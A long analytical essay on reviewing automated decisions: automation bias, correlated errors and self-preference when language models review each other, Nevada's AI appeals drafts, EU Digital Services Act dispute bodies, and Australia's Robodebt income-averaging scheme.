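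The frozen graph lowered the first scores. A randomly chosen reviewer who had seen the full graph had a 64% chance of giving the paper's evaluation a higher score than a randomly chosen reviewer who had seen the frozen one, with ties split evenly. After the revisions, the chance was 49% for the evaluation score and 50% for the overall score, so the two groups were practically indistinguishable. The researchers had expected anchoring but found no significant evidence of it.

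People can evidently change their minds when the new evidence is clear and nobody has to admit a mistake. The reviewers could blame a technical fault, and they had no employer with a stake in the answer. They were also revising their own opinion and had no program's verdict to consider. Other people's verdicts may have more influence. In an earlier study that Liu and colleagues cite, 47% of reviewers changed their scores after seeing invented scores attributed to colleagues.

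The two trials suggest that a claimant with new payslips has a better chance than research on automation bias implies. They give less reason for optimism about a claimant who has no new document and argues that the agency misread the old ones, because the reviewer then has to find the fault in the first decision herself.

One precaution is to have the reviewer write down a provisional answer before she sees the system's. Green considers this promising, and some experiments have found that it helps. It can only partly work on appeal, because people rarely appeal against an approval, so the reviewer almost always knows the system's answer before she opens the file. The deployer could still hide the system's score and reasons from her, or mix in some files that the system had approved.

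### When one AI model reviews another

A deployer could also give the appeal to a language model. Asking the model that made the first decision to look at the same file again would achieve little. A model from another company may also be less independent than it seems, because several studies have found that rival models make many of the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, when two models both answered a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies. When the researchers used one model to mark another's work, it gave credit for wrong answers that matched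 its own. An AI that reviewed appeals this way would uphold the mistakes it would have made itself.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in a test where nine models marked answers written by other models. Markers gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for those models' accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model from Alibaba marked a smaller Qwen model as 71% correct and a model from Meta as 67% correct, although the Meta model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51%, compared with 41% for the smaller Qwen model).

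Newer models are more accurate, but their remaining errors overlap heavily. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three competing companies, on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as expected by chance. Under the formula above, with an error rate of 8%, one of these models would repeat about 60% of another's mistakes. The reviewer who corrects only 400 of 1,000 wrong decisions is therefore a realistic example of one leading model checking another, at least on this kind of task.

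A weaker model might do better at the second look if it differs more from the first. Hossain and colleagues also tested small open-weight models, which anyone can download. These models were right only 66% of the time on the same task, but their errors had a correlation of 0.07 with those of the leading models. The following comparison is a rough calculation from the study's averages, using all six leading models it tested.

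| Model that reviews a leading model's decisions | Wrong decisions it corrects | Correct decisions it wrongly reverses |
|---|---|---|
| Another leading model | about 50% | about 6% |
| A small open-weight model | about 57% | about 33% |

The small model catches slightly more errors, but only because it disagrees so often. Leading models make few errors, so most of the small model's reversals would be mistakes. It might help pick out cases for a person to read, but no deployer should let it decide them.

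A panel of models doesn't solve the problem either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide how pairs of short texts relate to each other, for instance whether one contradicts the other. The study then estimated how many fully independent judges would provide as much information as the panel:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 provide about 2.2 effective votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong. A deployer that reported "nine out of nine models upheld this decision" would greatly overstate its evidence. People who labelled the same texts also shared errors, but fewer, and provided between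 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes. The comparison somewhat favours them, because a majority of human labels determined the right answers.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) is the closest of these tests to a legal appeal. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but someone who didn't already know the law could not have told which one was right.

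Systems that predict what will happen to a person, such as nH Predict, may have a similar problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of three older models on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. The correlation among human forecasters is typically between 0.1 and 0.3.

### Models that mark their own work

Some researchers think models are also biased towards their own output. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) used tasks that a computer can check, such as whether code passes a test. It compared how often each model wrongly passed its own failed work with how often it wrongly passed failed work from unrelated models. For several models, the rate was more than 50% higher for their own work. For GPT-5 judging code, it was about 20 times as high, although 97% of GPT-5's verdicts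 overall were correct. Other models showed little or no difference. Taking a majority vote among models from different developers reduced the bias but did not remove it.

Another possible explanation is that a model that fails a hard question cannot recognise a wrong answer to it, whoever wrote the answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by repeating earlier experiments. Where a model had preferred its own wrong answer, they replaced that answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The model often preferred the replacement too. On average, this effect accounted for about 90% of the apparent bias, and roughly half of the earlier findings were no longer statistically significant.

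When a model repeats its own mistake on appeal, the remedy depends on the cause. If the model favours text it recognises as its own, the deployer could have another program reword the first decision before the review. If the model can't solve the case, rewording won't help, and the review needs a different source of knowledge, such as a doctor or a payslip.

### Nevada's appeals assistant

Nevada now uses a language model in appeals against unemployment benefit decisions. A state employee called a referee holds a hearing with evidence and testimony, then has 30 days to issue a written ruling. Under the new process, a system built with Google analyses the hearing transcript and documents, checks them against the law and drafts a ruling, according to The Nevada Independent. The referee has to approve the draft, and checking it can take 10 to 30 minutes.

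The main argument for the tool is speed. During the pandemic, Nevada's weekly unemployment claims rose from about 20,000 to 200,000, which left a large backlog of appeals. Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) reports that the state and Google say the process is now four times faster, a large gain for someone who can't pay the rent. Delays elsewhere have been far worse. In 2017, injured US veterans waited an average of five to seven years for a ruling on a disability appeal, and an estimated 7% died while waiting, as Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*.

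A model could also make rulings more consistent. Two referees may read the same regulation differently, and one referee may read it differently when busy. A single model is more likely to apply the same reading to everyone. But if that reading is wrong, everyone who appeals gets the same wrong ruling, without the disagreement between referees that might have exposed the error.

State senator Skip Daly worries about how the tool will affect referees. "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it," he told The Nevada Independent. Research on automation bias partly supports him. But the referee has heard the witnesses, so she knows things that a transcript leaves out, and she could use them if she reached her own conclusion before opening the draft. Speed figures alone can't show whether referees defer to the drafts. Nevada would need to compare the tool's drafts with rulings by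 referees who had not seen them, and have someone else examine the cases where the two differed.

AI review may be most useful for decisions that nobody appeals, because a model is cheap enough to check them all. Suppose the reviewer with correlated errors from the worked case is a model that checks all 10,000 decisions. It would flag 800, half of them wrong, and a person could then examine those files and correct up to 400 errors. If only 11.5% of the people with wrong decisions appealed, even the reviewer with independent errors would correct only about 104. A mediocre check on every case can therefore find more mistakes than a good check on the few that people contest, as long as the model only flags files and doesn't close appeals.

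### What people want from a review

In *What's the Appeal?* (2022), Lyons and colleagues asked people to choose between hypothetical reviews of an algorithm's decision. The reviews differed in who conducted them, how they worked and how long they took. The researchers used conjoint analysis, which compares many such choices to estimate how much each feature matters. People preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick result. They also considered human review with participation the fairest.

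These preferences deserve respect, but they are not evidence about which review makes the fewest mistakes. One reason people gave for thinking a process fair was that it offered the best chance of a favourable outcome. A reviewer who reversed every decision would meet that standard very well, even if many of the reversals were wrong. People choosing between reviews also can't tell whether the human reviewer would work from the system's data or copy its answer. They may expect the reviewer to read the whole file with an open mind, when in practice the reviewer may have only ten minutes and already see the system's score.

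A human reviewer may still be worth having for other reasons. People may want to explain themselves to someone who can understand their situation, and they may accept an unwelcome decision more readily after doing so. EU law reflects a similar concern by barring online platforms from deciding users' complaints solely by automated means.

Of the things claimants want, taking part has the strongest link to accuracy, because claimants often have information that the system lacks. British disability reconsiderations, for example, changed a much larger share of awards after the benefits department began asking claimants for more evidence. Taking part makes a quick result harder, however, because somebody has to phone the claimant and wait for documents such as payslips.

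## Outside review when the platform holds the evidence

Helen Marsh could prove her agency wrong because she had her payslips. People who lose a social media account often have nothing comparable. Suppose a baker sells her cakes through Instagram, and the platform suspends her account for fraud. She can't open the account, so she can't see which post caused the suspension or show it to anyone. The platform has the post, her earlier warnings and the records of whatever program flagged her.

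The Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law on how online platforms moderate content, came fully into force in February 2024. It requires platforms to hear users' complaints themselves and lets users take disputes to a certified outside body.

Both people and software make the decisions in dispute. Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) counts 23.8 million content removals in the EU in the first half of 2025, excluding adverts and Marketplace listings. Software made 19.3 million of them, or 81%. Nearly half of all the removals were for spam, though. Software made about two-thirds of the other removals, and only 15% of those for bullying and harassment.

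### The platform's own review

Article 20 of the DSA governs the internal stage of an appeal. If a complaint shows that a post was neither illegal nor against the platform's rules, the platform must reverse its decision without undue delay. It must give reasons for its answer and tell the user about the outside bodies. According to Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, qualified staff must supervise these decisions, and the platform may not make them "solely on the basis of automated means".

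Article 20 is less clear about whether a person must read every complaint. The natural reading is that someone must, but an article on Verfassungsblog (2024) argues that the wording can be read to allow people to supervise at a higher level. On that view, a program could reject the baker's complaint while employees set its thresholds and checked some of its results. A platform could then satisfy Article 20 with a second program that has the same faults as the first.

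### Certified bodies outside the platform

Under Article 21, the baker can choose any certified body that covers her kind of dispute. She doesn't have to finish the platform's process first, and she can go to court at any stage. A national regulator certifies each body for up to five years and can withdraw the certificate. The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* lists nine certified bodies and sets out the conditions for certification. A body must be independent of platforms and users, including financially, and must have expertise in the disputes it takes. Its reviewers' pay must not depend on the outcome of a case. It must also be quick, cheap and easy to reach online.

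The platform bears nearly all the cost. Users pay nothing or a nominal fee, according to the article's text as Prighter reproduces it. If the user wins, the platform pays all the body's fees and refunds the user's reasonable expenses. If the platform wins, the user doesn't have to reimburse it unless she acted in obvious bad faith. The body's fees must be reasonable and may not exceed its costs.

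But the platform still makes the final decision, because the body can't impose a settlement on either side, though both must engage with it in good faith. Paddy Leerssen, who studies the DSA at the University of Amsterdam, told Tech Policy Press (2025) that the body's ruling can be seen as advisory. A platform may also decline to take part if a dispute about the same content, on the same grounds, has already been resolved.

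Some users have to complain to the platform first in practice, even though Article 21 does not require it. According to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2025), this happened when users reported a post to Facebook or Instagram and Meta left it up. Meta told them about the outside bodies, and issued the reference number that identifies the case, only after they had appealed to Meta and lost. The Appeals Centre, a non-profit in Dublin that hears disputes about six platforms, now also accepts cases without that number.

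### 165 million complaints

According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users contested 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own systems in two years, and the platforms reversed 30% of them. In the first half of 2025, outside bodies reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. The two counts cover different periods and platforms, but there were probably something like 20,000 internal complaints for every outside case.

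Outside review has grown since then. The Appeals Centre received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, and User Rights, a certified body in Berlin, received 8,749 in 2025. Over a roughly similar period, platforms rejected about 58 million complaints a year, if the two-year total was spread evenly. These two bodies therefore received about one dispute for every 1,800 rejections. In Medicaid, where few patients appeal further, 2% of upheld refusals reached a state hearing, which is a much larger share. The prospect of outside review can therefore have hardly any effect on how a platform treats an ordinary complaint.

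Sending all these disputes to outside reviewers would be a much larger task than it is in Medicare Advantage, where every refusal that an insurer upholds goes to an outside reviewer automatically. Those insurers upheld only about 91,000 refusals in all of 2024, while platforms reject about 158,000 complaints a day. The Appeals Centre issued some 10,300 decisions in a year, so reviewing every rejected complaint would take about 5,600 bodies of that size. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each complaint, the reading alone would take about 6,000 full-time staff. At a hypothetical fee of €50 a case, platforms would pay €2.9 billion a year.

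Companies of this size could perhaps afford that. But somebody would also have to find each post and send it out with enough context to judge it, in dozens of languages. Outside bodies facing that workload would probably turn to software themselves, and users would then get another automated review.

Sending all appeals outside the platform would also remove an internal stage that corrects many errors quickly. In an average hour, platforms reversed more of their own decisions than the Appeals Centre overturned in a year after reviewing the content. The Appeals Centre took an average of 65 days to reach a decision, which is a long time for a baker who relies on an account to reach customers.

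Platforms may still judge complaints badly. They rejected about 115 million of them in two years, and nobody knows how many of those rejections were wrong. If only 1% were, platforms upheld more than a million mistaken decisions about people or posts after a second look. An outside body could check a random sample of the rejections and reserve full reviews for the most harmful decisions, such as removing an account.

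Platforms can also influence how many disputes reach outside bodies. TikTok mentioned these bodies in small grey text at the bottom of the screen when users wanted a post taken down, and the Appeals Centre thinks such choices largely explain why it receives so many more disputes about Facebook. Pinterest doesn't fit that explanation well. It linked users directly to the Commission's list, both in its appeals process and in its explanations of decisions, yet the Appeals Centre received only eight eligible disputes about it in seven months. Pinterest has fewer users, and they may also have less to dispute.

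### When the platform sends nothing

Once the Appeals Centre accepts a dispute, it asks the platform for the content. Its reviewers decide whether the platform followed its own rules, with reference to human rights. If the platform does not send the content within 30 days, the Centre can issue a default decision for the complainant.

Most decisions are now default decisions. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) reports 10,285 decisions from April 2025 to March 2026, of which 7,378 (72%) were default decisions. In the other 2,907 cases, reviewers saw the content and disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. The results depended heavily on what the user was complaining about.

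| Complaint | Eligible disputes | Decisions after seeing the content | Share of those reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The platform left up a harmful post | nearly 5,000 | over 2,100 | 63% |
| The platform removed my post | about 2,000 | nearly 600 | 52% |
| The platform suspended my account | over 5,000 | fewer than 150 | 35% |

The third column largely reflects who can get at the evidence. A post that the platform left up is still online, so the reviewers can open the user's link even if the platform ignores them. YouTube sent the centre no content before September 2025, but the centre still decided 16 YouTube hate speech disputes by opening users' links. Once a post is removed, the reviewers depend on the platform. They depend on it even more when an account is suspended, because they need to know which post led to the suspension. The centre asks for the last item that supposedly broke the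 rules, but sometimes it gets only the short description from the user's profile, which is of little use.

User Rights has the same difficulty in disputes about restricted content that it expects the platform to supply. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that in 2025 it decided 66% of these disputes on the basis of missing information, nearly all of them in the complainant's favor.

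If the baker gets a default decision, she receives a letter saying she has won, but nobody outside Instagram has looked at her case, and her account stays closed unless Instagram chooses to reopen it. The Appeals Centre hears every week from users frustrated by this.

A default decision is also a poor guide to who was right, because it favours every user whose content the reviewers never saw. If the 35% reversal rate for suspensions applied to the roughly 4,900 eligible cases of this kind, about 1,700 of those users would have deserved their accounts back and 3,200 would not. Some of the 3,200 may have been running scams. A platform therefore has a good reason not to reopen every account because of a default decision, but only because it withheld the content.

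The 35% figure may be misleading. In most appeals, complainants decide which cases a reviewer sees, but here the platforms also had a large influence, because reviewers could judge only the suspensions for which a platform sent material. If the platforms sent the cases they expected to win, the true share of wrong suspensions is higher. If they sent whichever records were easiest to find, it could be higher or lower. Fewer than 150 cases out of more than 5,000 are not enough to determine the true share.

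Default decisions make more sense as a penalty for platforms that don't respond, but a penalty works only if it has consequences. If a default decision automatically reopened the account, a platform would have a strong reason to find the post within 30 days. Under Article 21, however, the platform can ignore the ruling. It owes the Appeals Centre a fee for each dispute the centre decides, whoever wins, so losing adds very little to what it pays.

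### What the platforms say about it

YouTube has given the fullest explanation. In Courthouse News' *EU watchdog overturns social media giants in most user appeals* (2025), a spokesperson said that the Appeals Centre lacked the privacy safeguards YouTube needed to share user data, and that YouTube would not share any without an agreement that complied with EU data protection law. The spokesperson added that creators could still use YouTube's own appeals system.

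The privacy concern was fair, because a disputed video or comment can contain personal information about people uninvolved in the dispute. YouTube began to send content once it and Appeals Centre Europe had signed an agreement, which suggests that privacy was a real obstacle. But the agreement took about a year, and Appeals Centre Europe says that YouTube still considers comments to be outside the DSA.

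TikTok gave more practical reasons. It told the Appeals Centre that it couldn't find some posts and that other disputes fell outside the centre's remit. Unlike Meta, TikTok gave users no reference number, so its employees had to search for posts by hand. Eder and colleagues describe a similar problem at platforms that spread their moderation records over several internal systems. Another certified body, in Austria, said that the platforms' complicated registration process hindered co-operation in about 44% of its admissible cases.

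Meta has a reference number system and has sent the centre hundreds of posts, but it supplied content for fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes over suspended accounts. The BBC asked Meta for comment in May 2026 and apparently got no answer in time for its story, which the Ghanaian site MyJoyOnline republished. According to that story, Meta had often lifted bans after the BBC raised individual cases with it. Meta can evidently look up a suspension when it has a reason to, although this is easier for a few cases raised by journalists than for thousands of disputes.

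A platform's claim that it can't find the post is also hard to reconcile with Article 20, which requires the platform to review the suspension itself if the user complains, and to give reasons. Either its reviewer saw the post, and the platform would have to explain why it can't find it now, or the reviewer didn't, and the internal review can't have been worth much. Some posts may have disappeared in the meantime, since the centre accepts suspensions up to six months old, but that is a reason to keep the evidence until the time for appeal has passed. Britain's Post Office, which controlled the records of the accounting system it used against its own branch managers, is a much graver example of what can happen when only one side can examine the records.

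The European Commission said in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025) that Facebook and Instagram appeared to breach the duty to let users challenge moderation decisions effectively. The finding was preliminary, and Meta could still contest it.

### How much the reversal rates prove

Headline figures from both bodies need careful reading because they count default decisions as wins for the user. With these included, the Appeals Centre ruled against platforms in 88% of its decisions. The combined figure in its first report was 77%. Two-thirds of those rulings were default decisions, which found only that the platform had failed in its duty to reply, but Courthouse News took the figure as evidence of how often platforms "got it wrong". User Rights' overall figure of 84.4% also includes default decisions, and it falls to 72.1% for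 cases that received a substantive legal review.

The cases reviewers did see were not typical either. Three campaigning organisations, from Slovakia, Poland and Belgium, submitted more than 1,000 of the roughly 2,100 posts the Appeals Centre examined that platforms had left online. These organisations look for hate speech that platforms have missed, and the centre agreed with them 68% of the time. Without their disputes, its overall reversal rate would fall from 59% to about 54%, which is still high.

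The BBC story misreported such a number, saying that 83% of potential hate speech on TikTok "was not taken down". The centre had disagreed with TikTok in 83% of the 291 hate speech disputes it reviewed. All 291 were about posts that TikTok had left up, so the figure doesn't measure how much hate speech TikTok removes.

Some of the reversals are disagreements about what a rule means. A user in France asked Facebook to remove a post claiming that people who don't identify as strictly male or female should see a psychiatrist. Meta found that the post broke no rule. The Appeals Centre recommended removing it because of Meta's stated opposition to harmful stereotypes and its general principles of voice, dignity and safety. That is a defensible reading of Meta's policy, but Meta wrote the policy and read it differently. A mistake about whether a photo shows a medical self-examination is much easier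 to recognise.

Both bodies are also reporting on themselves, and each has an interest in showing that platforms need correcting. Two of the five people who wrote the article on User Rights' figures work for User Rights, and the other three for a company that sells moderation software. Between April 2024 and July 2025, HateAid (2025), a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, reported illegal posts to very large platforms, filed internal complaints and took some disputes to outside bodies. It found serious deficiencies in how platforms had put the new rights into practice. HateAid campaigns on the subject, so it isn't neutral, but it went through the process as a user.

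### Rulings that platforms can ignore

After a user wins an appeal, the platform still has to carry out the ruling. By the end of August 2025, Appeals Centre Europe had found that Meta and TikTok each carried out about half of the rulings against them, excluding those they had not answered. TikTok had answered 20 of roughly 170 rulings and carried out 10. Meta had carried out about 100 of roughly 1,000. With unanswered rulings included, TikTok was known to have carried out about 6% and Meta 10%. Both shares may have risen later, because the centre issued more than half of its decisions in August and the platforms had had little time to reply.

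User Rights asks platforms in a standard way whether they have carried out its rulings, so its figures are more complete. Eder and colleagues explain the two measures it uses.

| Measure used by User Rights, 2025 | TikTok | LinkedIn | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| The platform ended up treating the content as User Rights recommended | nearly 90% | not given | about 13% |
| The complainant got what they wanted | 69% | 53% | below 7% |

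The first measure favors platforms because it includes disputes in which User Rights agreed with the platform, leaving nothing to carry out, and disputes in which the platform corrected itself before any ruling. The second excludes cases the complainant lost. On either measure, the gap between TikTok and Meta is very large, although the same law applies to both. Platforms can ignore the rulings because they are not binding, but whether a platform does so evidently depends on its own policy.

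Meta appears to have ignored more than just default decisions. Ignoring those would be easier to excuse, because they give Meta no new reason to change its mind. In the three campaigning organisations' disputes, the Appeals Centre examined the content in every case and sent more than 1,000 decisions to Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. It knew of only a handful that the platforms had carried out. They had rejected the others or not replied.

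Thomas Hughes, the Appeals Centre's chief executive, argues in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* (2026) that the rulings still matter because they prompt platforms to reconsider and, taken together, reveal recurring faults in moderation. For example, the three organisations' disputes showed that the platforms' checks were missing hate speech in Slovak and Polish, and the centre passed this on to regulators. The DSA requires very large platforms to reduce systemic risks, and it names carrying out the outside bodies' rulings as one way to do so. Platforms must also publish the share of rulings they carry out, so a regulator can compare their account with that of the outside bodies.

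This is a reasonable defence of the system as a source of data, and the data might in time improve moderation for people who never complain. But it does little for the baker, who asked for her account back and won't regain her customers through a regulator's report on systemic risk in two years' time.

Making the rulings binding would create other problems. CCIA Europe's *DSA Recommendations on out of court dispute settlement bodies* (2024), from an association of technology companies, warned that bodies with different or insufficient expertise could make inconsistent decisions. Nine bodies with overlapping remits could well reach opposite conclusions about similar posts. Platforms would also want a right to appeal binding rulings, and another body or a court would have to hear those appeals. A narrower change would be to make only default decisions binding, since a platform could avoid all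 of them by sending the content.

### Who pays the reviewers

Someone who depends on a platform for money may be reluctant to rule against it. The Appeals Centre began with a one-off grant from the Oversight Board Trust, which Meta set up to finance its Oversight Board. Hodge reports in *Meta-backed EU appeals body facing conflicts of interest concerns* that the grant was $15 million. The centre's chief executive had also been a founding director of the Oversight Board.

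Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, examined these links when it certified the centre in September 2024. Its *Information Note re the decision to certify the Appeals Centre Europe* (2025) explains that the Trust could not take the grant back or renew it, and that Meta had given up control of the Trust's assets. The regulator also checked the reviewers' contracts and found that their pay did not depend on the outcome of disputes or on how many they handled.

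The centre's board was the weakest point. All three of its founding non-executive directors were trustees of the Oversight Board Trust when the centre applied. One left in early 2025 and three directors with no such ties joined. The regulator said it was satisfied that the centre operated independently of the Trust "following the appointment" of these new directors, who joined some months after it had granted the certificate.

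The centre's decisions show no sign of favouring Meta. In disputes over posts that platforms had removed or left up, its reviewers overturned 61% of the Meta decisions they examined and the same share of TikTok's. Equal rates could still conceal some leniency towards Meta if its decisions had been much worse than TikTok's, but a body that wanted to please Meta would be unlikely to publish such detailed complaints about it. According to RTÉ's *Increase in complaints to Dublin-based social media appeals body*, the centre is now funded by the fees it charges platforms for each case.

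Those fees also raise the opposite worry, that bodies will favour users. The user chooses the body and the platform pays, so a body that wants more cases has a reason to become known for ruling in users' favour. Gujarat's auditors favoured the factories that chose them, but here the complainant chooses, so any bias should favour the complainant. Competition for cases may also increase. The Law Society of Ireland's *Private firm to adjudicate on disputes under DSA* reports that a private firm will decide disputes in Ireland alongside the Appeals Centre.

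The DSA's rules on fees, pay and certification limit this incentive. A review body makes no profit from extra cases, though they can still fund a larger staff and make the institution more important. A platform can also decline to follow a ruling it thinks is biased.

The Appeals Centre often sides with the platform. It upheld all 12 misinformation removals it reviewed, and all 19 decisions to leave up posts that users had reported under the restricted goods rules. It also sided with the platform in about two-thirds of the suspensions it could examine. User Rights reverses 72.1% of decisions in its substantive reviews, compared with 59% for the Appeals Centre, but the two hear different cases. To find out whether one is more generous, a regulator could give both the same files and compare the results. It could also assign users to bodies at random, as the Gujarat researchers did with auditors,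 though users would then lose their right to choose.

The fees look most problematic for default decisions. If the Appeals Centre charges for them as it does for other decisions, it earns money from disputes it could not review. Apart from the fees, it has every reason to want the content, and it keeps asking for it. But a platform could fairly ask to pay less for a default decision than for a full review, because the law ties fees to costs and a default decision must cost far less to produce.

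### A court of Meta's own

Unlike the Appeals Centre, Meta's Oversight Board covers only Meta's platforms, and its decisions on individual posts and accounts bind the company. The Board chooses a small number of difficult cases from around the world and judges them against international human rights standards. It can also recommend policy changes, which Meta has to respond to publicly but doesn't have to adopt.

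The Appeals Centre, by contrast, must give a decision to every eligible person who asks. Meta has accepted binding rulings from the Board, which takes few cases, while the Centre's thousands of rulings remain advisory. This is understandable, since a binding decision on one post hardly burdens the company. But users can get the stronger remedy only if the Board finds their cases interesting enough to choose.

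The Board can still address problems that no single user could raise. The Oversight Board's *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* agreed with Meta about the account in question, but it also called for users to be told whether and how AI took part in reviewing them. It wanted people with disabled accounts to have a fair appeal in which they could explain themselves in writing. Either change would help the baker more than a default decision does, because she could at least tell Instagram's reviewer that the cakes were real. Both are recommendations, which Meta is free to decline.

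## What happens after an outside body finds the system wrong

Meta doesn't have to respond to most outside rulings against it. A government department usually has to obey a tribunal, but it can apply the ruling only to the case the tribunal decided and treat everyone else as before. Australia's Department of Human Services did this with the Robodebt scheme from 2017 until late 2019. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, puts the total at 794,000 debts without a legal basis, raised against 526,000 people.

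The software only matched records and did some division. Carney, a retired law professor, thinks the scheme barely qualifies as automated decision-making. He had himself ruled against it as a member of the tribunal in its first year of full operation.

### How a year's pay became a debt

Australian unemployment and student benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. The tax office knew what employers had paid someone, but often only as a total for the year. Before Robodebt, when this total didn't match what the person had declared, an officer might examine the file, contact the person and ask the employer for details. Officers did this for about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year.

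A public inquiry, the Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes, described the new method in an overview that Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints. The department now sent 20,000 letters a week asking people to explain the mismatch online. If they didn't reply, or simply confirmed the tax office's figure, the program used income averaging, which spread the figure evenly over the fortnights, as Michigan's software did with quarterly wages.

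Suppose a man earns $2,000 a fortnight for half a year, loses his job, and claims a benefit for the other 13 fortnights. Under invented rules, he may earn $300 a fortnight before his benefit falls, and then loses 50 cents for every further dollar. He earns nothing while on the benefit and reports this correctly, so he owes nothing. The program reaches a different result:

Average income = $26,000 / 26 = $1,000 a fortnight

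Alleged overpayment = ($1,000 − $300) × 0.5 = $350 a fortnight

Alleged debt = 13 × $350 = $4,550

The department also added a 10% penalty, so he would receive a demand for $5,005.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but many people on benefits don't. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report for the inquiry, explains on Austaxpolicy that averaging was especially unsuitable for students, because the academic year and the tax year begin at different times.

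The man could have cleared himself with his payslips, but the scheme looked back about five years, and the department's own website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Many people never saw the letter because it went to an old address. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people had made contact. By 27 January 2017, the program had used averages to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those it had processed online.

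### Internal review under the same rule

People who objected had to go through two internal reviews before they could reach a tribunal, first by the original decision-maker and then by an authorised review officer. The law required only the second. According to Carney, the department also avoided making the formal final decision that people needed to appeal externally.

Elizabeth Bundy ran the department's internal reviews in 2017. She told the inquiry that averaging could produce inaccurate debts, but that people in the department believed they could rely on tax data, as The New Daily's *Senior official admits ‘flawed assumptions’ underpinned robodebt* (2023) reports. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, had advised their department that averaging might not comply with the law. Bundy had read neither that advice nor the tribunal's leading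 ruling against the scheme.

In The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling*, she said that the tribunal made 13,000 decisions a year and her branch of 400 people could not read them all. She also said that it was an extremely busy time and that she had assumed the legal questions "had been resolved". The workload is a fair reason for not reading most rulings, but somebody could have picked out the important ones, so it does little to excuse missing a ruling that rejected the method behind thousands of the department's debts.

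Bundy also defended averaging as a last resort, which the department used only after failing twice to contact someone. The inquiry's lawyer pointed out that the department had other ways to get the information, such as asking the employer, as officers had done before.

Staff who had doubts got similar advice from Brian Sparkes, a lawyer in the department. When they asked whether to write off a debt after the tribunal's ruling, he replied that they could still raise one if they had tried other ways of finding the person's income, according to InDaily's *Robodebt* (2023). A reviewer who followed this advice could cancel a debt if the person produced payslips, but would otherwise reach the same result as the program, because the advice rested on the same mistaken view of the law.

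Nobody knows how many people asked for internal review and lost. The department had not marked its Robodebt cases, so staff had to search files by hand for suspiciously uniform fortnightly income just to find the cases that reached the tribunal.

### What the tribunal decided

The Administrative Appeals Tribunal offered merits review at two levels. At the first, a tribunal member heard the applicant in private, normally without anyone from the department, and the tribunal did not publish the decision. Either side could then ask for a second review, in which both had to appear and the tribunal usually published its decision.

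Carney heard his first Robodebt case at the lower level in March 2017. He ordered the department to answer specific questions of law and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend, and its written submissions did not answer two of the questions or discuss whether averaging was lawful. Carney ruled that averages from tax data could not prove an overpayment and therefore could not create a debt in law.

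Other members disagreed. Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, reports the inquiry's count for 2016 to 2022. In 431 first-level decisions, members questioned the legal basis for averaging, and in about 114 they accepted it as appropriate in the circumstances. Some of the 114 may have been correct, because an average can be good evidence when a person's pay was steady. Carney counts only about 210 rulings against the scheme, apparently because he uses a narrower definition.

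Either figure is tiny compared with the number of debts. Carney calculates that one debt in 2,000 reached the tribunal, about 400 in total. Even if its members had cancelled every debt they reviewed, 99.95% would have remained.

### Why the department did not appeal

When a member told the department to recalculate a debt, it looked for other evidence and recalculated that debt, but kept averaging everyone else's income. It never appealed these rulings to the second level.

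The department had some reasons not to treat a first-level ruling as final. The member had usually heard only one side, and another member might decide the opposite, so an agency that rewrote its software after every such ruling could end up changing it back and forth. The department relied on these disagreements to justify continuing. But an agency can ask a higher body to settle the question. Under their own litigation principles, the two departments were supposed to consider an appeal when a significant point of law needed clarifying.

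The department's lawyers gave another explanation, that they saw no grounds for an appeal because they had found no error of law in the adverse rulings. This is hard to reconcile with the department continuing to raise debts from averages. If Carney had made no legal error, averages could not prove a debt, and the department should not have raised more debts that way. The second level of appeal was also a full merits review, so the department did not need to find a legal error to appeal.

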